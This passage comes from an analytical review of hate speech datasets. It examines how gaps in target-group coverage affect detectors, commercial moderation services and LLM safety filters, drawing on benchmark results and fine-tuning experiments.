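Another way to test a definition is to train a detector on the dataset and see what it has learned. In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) did this for six datasets, three of which are among the 15. They split each definition into aspects, such as the groups it covers and whether it includes stereotypes or calls for violence. Then they trained two language models on each dataset and tested them on HateCheck, a set of simple sentences written to probe hate speech detectors. Because the sentences are so simple, the researchers expected at least 80% accuracy on every aspect a definition includes.

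The models often performed poorly. Those trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets did badly on both race and gender, the two subjects of that dataset. A keyword search suggested that this was because the training data, though labeled for racism and sexism, had few examples aimed at Black or trans people. Only 64 tweets contained the word "black", 11 of them labeled "racist", and only two tweets labeled "sexist" mentioned trans people.

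Missing examples are only part of the explanation. Three of the six datasets have a separate label for texts that are offensive or abusive but not hateful. When Khurana and colleagues removed the texts with that label, accuracy rose on most aspects, even though the models had no new examples of hate to learn from. A model can apparently fail to reflect a definition because the labels are hard to tell apart, even if the data contain the right targets.

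### Advice to dataset makers

Yu and colleagues recommend that dataset makers name their targets in the definition, the sampling strategy, the instructions to annotators and, if possible, the labels. They also recommend that makers look for targets they didn't intend to include and report how they dealt with them. Finally, they suggest positionality statements, in which researchers describe their background and views, since these can influence which groups they think of.

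Wang and colleagues cite the review and agree with it about openness, but they set a different standard for a good dataset. They argue that every definition of hate speech is what the sociologist Max Weber called an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified picture that brings out some features of a phenomenon and leaves out others, so no definition could be complete. They therefore think a dataset should be judged by whether it serves its purpose, and that its makers should document the value judgments behind it. By that standard, HatEval is not defective for containing little or no hate against disabled people, because it was built for a competition about hate against women and immigrants.

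This standard is fair to dataset makers, and it corrects the impression, which a reader could take from the review, that every dataset ought to cover every group. It is less helpful to the many people who reuse datasets for other purposes. A developer who trains a general moderation tool on HatEval needs to know which groups are in the texts, and can't fully learn that from the dataset's original purpose. For these users, the review's most valuable advice is that dataset makers should report unintended targets.

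A team could follow that advice with little work by reading 300 randomly chosen hateful posts and noting whom each one attacks, instead of labeling the target of every text. If 16% of the posts had a target missing from the definition, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Reading the posts would be more informative than the keyword search, because a reader can tell an attack on a group from a mention of it.

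## What gaps in coverage do to detectors and safety filters

Yu and colleagues studied datasets because detectors learn from them. They didn't train or test a detector, so their warnings about neglected groups are inferences from the datasets and from other researchers' findings. They wrote about content moderation on online platforms, but developers now also use such detectors as safety filters for language models. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HATEBENCH*, list three such uses: removing hate speech from training data, measuring how much of it a model produces, and screening conversations with users. Errors can do harm in each use. For instance, a filter that flags harmless mentions of gay people would remove ordinary text about them from the training data.

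### Three routes to error

The simplest problem is a shortage of examples. A detector trained on almost no insults against old people is likely to miss new ones. This raises its false negative rate, the share of hateful texts it misses.

A group can also appear in a dataset mostly as a target of hate. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) searched HateXplain, a widely used dataset of social media posts, for neutral identity words such as "women", "gay" and "Muslim". Of the sentences with these words, 85% were labeled hate speech, as were 97% of those with words for Muslims. A detector that flagged every mention of Muslims would be right 97% of the time on such data, so training favors this shortcut. Such a detector would also flag a post about a Muslim neighbor's wedding, which raises its false positive rate (the share of harmless texts it flags). Adding more hateful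 examples would make this worse. To cover a group well, a dataset also needs harmless posts about it, and the review's counts don't show whether datasets have them.

Finally, a dataset can include a target its makers never named alongside one they did. The review's warning about detectors that flag opposition to left-wing politics is an example, since a detector trained on sexist tweets could learn to react to the vocabulary of arguments about feminism. None of the studies below tests this directly.

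*Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) found a similar shortcut based on emotions instead of targets. HateBERT, an open-source detector, correctly classified 91% of harmless posts that expressed positive emotions but only 32% of those that expressed negative ones, such as sadness about discrimination. It had apparently learned to treat negative emotion as a sign of hate. Llama Guard 3, a newer safety filter from Meta, did much better, and its larger version correctly classified 94% of the negative posts.

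An overall score can hide all of these errors. Suppose a detector catches 95% of 900 hateful posts about well-covered groups and 40% of 100 posts about a neglected one. Overall, it catches 895 of the 1,000 posts, or 89.5%. A developer who saw only this figure would have no reason to suspect that the detector misses most hate against one group.

### An audit of commercial services

In their main study, Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services: Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation tool, Google's text moderation and Google's Perspective. Between March and August 2024, they sent the services about five million queries from four datasets and compared the results for eight groups.

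The services missed a lot of hate that contains no slurs. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate written partly by a language model, Amazon missed 52% of the hateful texts and Perspective missed 75%. On Civil Comments, a dataset of longer and more explicit comments, Amazon missed 8% and Perspective missed 21%.

The table shows how well each service ranked hateful ToxiGen texts above harmless ones, where 100% is a perfect ranking and 50% is no better than guessing. For each group, half of the texts were about that group and half came from the whole dataset.

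| Service | Women | Disabled people | LGBTQIA+ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 86% | 80% | 69% |
| Google | 76% | 41% | 57% |
| Microsoft | 71% | 68% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 82% | 93% | 86% |
| Perspective | 90% | 82% | 73% |

Coverage in public datasets does not alone determine how well a service scores for a group. Disabled people have the least coverage of the eight groups, but only Google has its worst score for them. OpenAI has its best score for them, and the other three services score better for them than for LGBTQIA+ people, whom far more datasets cover. Hartmann and colleagues nevertheless report that most services often miss hate against disabled people. Both findings can be true, because a service can rank texts well and still miss many hateful ones if its cutoff for flagging is too high. A developer could fix that by lowering the cutoff, without new data.

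Google's problem was flagging harmless text as hateful. Its false positive rate on ToxiGen reached 99% for some groups, and disabled and Jewish people were the worst affected. It flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, though half of the 400 were harmless.

The services made both kinds of error with LGBTQIA+ people. To isolate the effect of identity words, the researchers compared scores for pairs of sentences such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great". All five services gave higher hate scores to the LGBTQIA+ versions. The word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Yet the services also missed coded attacks on LGBTQIA+ people when the attacks contained no identity word. This pattern would be expected if the services had learned from data in which "gay" appears mostly in insults. More than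 a hundred datasets cover sexuality, but detectors trained on them can still give harmless sentences high hate scores if few of the examples are harmless.

The word-swap test was almost useless for disability because the researchers could use only 31 sentences about it, compared with 4,140 about Muslims. One of their two sources had no sentences about disability, and the other had few. Thin coverage affects the tests as well as the detectors, so a service may be unfair to a neglected group without anyone being able to measure it.

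The services also tended to miss hate against Asian and Latin American people, and words for Latin Americans often received lower hate scores than "white". Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the training data contain too few attacks on these groups. If so, counting datasets by category would miss the shortage, because race is the category that the most datasets cover. But the companies keep their training data secret, so the audit can't show the cause of any of these errors. The services may have changed since 2024.

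### Results for individual groups

For PersonaHate, Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on the 7,838 texts about 34 groups that Shen and colleagues had collected from language models and labeled by hand. They report F1 scores, which combine precision $P$, the share of flagged texts that are hateful, with recall $R$, the share of hateful texts that the filter flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

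The filter scored 89.6% for religion, 87.8% for national origin, 85.1% for disability, 84.2% for gender, 83.4% for race and 78.3% for sexuality. Again, the scores don't follow the number of public datasets, since race and gender have more than disability but scored lower. Within these categories, the lowest-scoring groups were straight people (63.5%) and men (73.8%). Hate against them is probably rare in training data, but hate against Christians is presumably rare too, and that group had the highest score (92.8%).

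Differences like these may not carry over to other texts. Shen and colleagues found that on texts written by language models, Perspective had an F1 score of 83% for straight people and 67% for gay people. On posts written by people, the order reversed, with 76% for straight people and 80% for gay people. A ranking of groups from a single test set is therefore weak evidence about the groups themselves.

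The results for age fit the coverage explanation better. Zhang and colleagues used a benchmark of hate on topics that emerged after most datasets were collected, including ageism and anti-Asian hate.

| Model or service | Ageism (F1) | Anti-Asian hate (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 42.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.1% | 85.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.8% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 77.6% |
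| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 10.4% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.5% | 85.0% |

All 11 existing models and services in the test did worse on ageism, but the exact scores are less certain. Zhang and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 3% of the ageist posts. With recall that low, even perfect precision would give an F1 of about 6%, not the reported 34.7%. Some of the scores may be averages over hateful and harmless posts, in which case they understate the failure.

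The gap may also come from a company's policy, not just a shortage of examples. OpenAI's definition of hate, as Shen and colleagues quote it, lists race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste, but not age. A moderation tool that let an ageist post through would be following that definition, and more training data labeled under the same policy wouldn't close the gap.

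### Does adding examples help?

Adding missing examples is one way to test whether their absence causes errors. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 540 synthetic examples covering the benchmark's six topics. On ageism, Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, rose from 49.8% to 68.5%, and Cardiff-RoBERTa, an existing detector, rose from 42.5% to 61.5%. So a small number of examples can make a large difference, though they may have helped partly by establishing that attacks on people for their age count as hate. Even after training, ageism was the weakest topic for all three models.

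In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether it is better to cover more groups or to have more examples. They trained the same small model on 10,000 texts each time, about either 5 or 34 groups, and tested it on four datasets. The average F1 rose from 72.4% with 5 groups to 74.7% with 34 according to their table, but from 69.1% to 75.8% according to their text. Broader coverage scored higher in both versions, but the gain is about two points in the table and nearly seven in the text. With 2,000 texts from a more varied set of language models, going from one group to 34 added only 1.8 points according to the table and 0.4 according to the text.

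Zhang and colleagues also attribute a much larger gain, 10.2 points, to group coverage. This figure matches the difference in their table between a model trained on 2,000 texts about one group and a model trained on 10,000 texts about 34 groups. If the figure comes from that comparison, the gain is partly due to the larger training set.

One experiment covered 12 groups that a small language model had handled badly. For each group, it compared a version trained on about 2,000 examples about that group alone with a version trained on 67,000 examples about all 34 groups. The average F1 was 55.6% with the small sets and 79.9% with the large one. The experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of size. It does show that a detector can learn a lot about hate against one group from examples about others, because the large set is balanced and so has only about 2,000 examples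 for each group. For physical disability, F1 rose from 57.0% to 75.5%, although nearly all the additional examples were about other groups. A gap in coverage may therefore do less damage in a large, varied dataset than in a small one.

Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, trained a detector on 1,000 social media posts and measured its F1 score for seven targets. Posts about disability were rare, but the detector did better on them (69.8%) than on posts about gender (63.5%), which were common. It did worst on religion (48.5%), origin (49.7%) and age (54.5%). Casula and Tonelli suggest that the breadth of a category matters as well as the number of posts about it, since people insult each religion or nationality in different ways. A hundred posts spread over ten religions include fewer examples of each kind of insult than a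 hundred posts about one narrow group.

They then added about 30,000 synthetic examples. Some came from language models, and others were copies of the original posts with a few words replaced, inserted, moved or deleted. The simple edits worked better for every target except age, raising F1 from 48.5% to 60.1% for religion and from 69.8% to 79.9% for disability.

Much of this improvement seems to come from longer training on the same posts rather than from better coverage, so it doesn't prove that the detector lacked examples of these groups. Casula and Tonelli also tried repeating the original 1,000 posts until they had 31,000, which adds no information about any group. This alone raised the score for religion to 57.1%, about three quarters of the gain from the edits.

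### Identical sentences about different groups

In all these comparisons, the hateful texts about one group differ from those about another in more than the target. One set may contain more slurs, for example. Jin and colleagues avoided this by filling 333 sentence templates from HateCheck with each of seven groups in turn, as in "I hate women" and "I hate immigrants". All five detectors they tested gave higher hate scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower ones to sentences about women and disabled people.

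These differences affect how much hate a detector catches. On a second set of more natural sentences, Perspective caught 97% of the hate against Black people but only 62% against women and 55% against disabled people. After Jin and colleagues corrected its scores for the average difference between groups, it caught 78% of the hate against women and 75% against disabled people, with few additional false alarms. The larger Llama Guard 3 performed more evenly across groups, catching 93% of the hate against disabled people, but it still caught only 83% against women and 79% against immigrants. The correction barely helped it because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1.

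The low figures for women are hard to explain by a lack of data, because gender is second only to race in the review's counts. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found the same weakness in recent language models. They asked four models from Chinese companies to classify 421 HateCheck templates, 325 of them hateful, each filled with the same seven groups. For every group $g$ they calculated an excess miss rate:

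$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the set of hateful templates, and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model misses template $t$ when it is about group $g$, and 0 otherwise. If a model misses 10% of the sentences about women and an average of 2% of the matching sentences about the other six groups, its excess for women is 8 percentage points.

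All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95%. Yet the excess for women was 8.3 points for Hy4 Preview, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two sentences about women.

The models also had to explain their answers. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but described the same sentence about women as "personal dislike toward a specific individual". Such contrasts appeared in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 classified as hate speech for another group but not for women. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the pattern suggests that these models recognize women as a protected group and still treat hostility toward them as personal dislike.

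Some of these answers are defensible. People say "that woman" about a stranger without meaning anything by her sex, but they seldom say "that trans person" unless the identity matters to them. A threat to murder "that woman" is therefore weaker evidence of hatred of a group than the same threat against "that trans person", even though HateCheck labels both as hateful. Not all the errors are defensible, since Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening."

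The gap in false alarms was also smaller on the identical sentences. In the full test set, GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the identical sentences, its excess for Black people was only 3.6 points. Most of its false alarms involved slurs that Black people have reclaimed, and the test set includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. A platform that removed such posts would still silence people, but a model can make this error without being more likely to flag harmless sentences about Black people in general.

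### Filters that follow a written policy

A developer can now give a language model a written policy to apply, instead of training a detector on labeled posts. This seems to solve the coverage problem, because adding a group takes one word in the policy rather than thousands of posts in a dataset.

Wang and Song tested this idea by adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which names sex as a protected characteristic, to the instructions. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, changes small enough to be due to chance. The definition doesn't list immigrants, and adding it made Hy4 worse for them. Hy4's excess rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and it missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants weren't among the protected groups.

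An omission in a policy can do the same damage as a gap in a dataset, and it takes effect at once. The policy's author could add immigrants to the list, but the results for women show that naming a group doesn't guarantee equal treatment. A policy would probably also have to explain difficult cases, such as whether hostility toward "women like you" counts as an attack on women. Wang and Song tried only one definition, so a more detailed one might work better.

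The labeled examples that developers use to test such filters have gaps too. HateCheck, one of these tests, covers women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. It has no sentences about age, body image or class, so a filter could pass and still miss most hate against old, fat or poor people.
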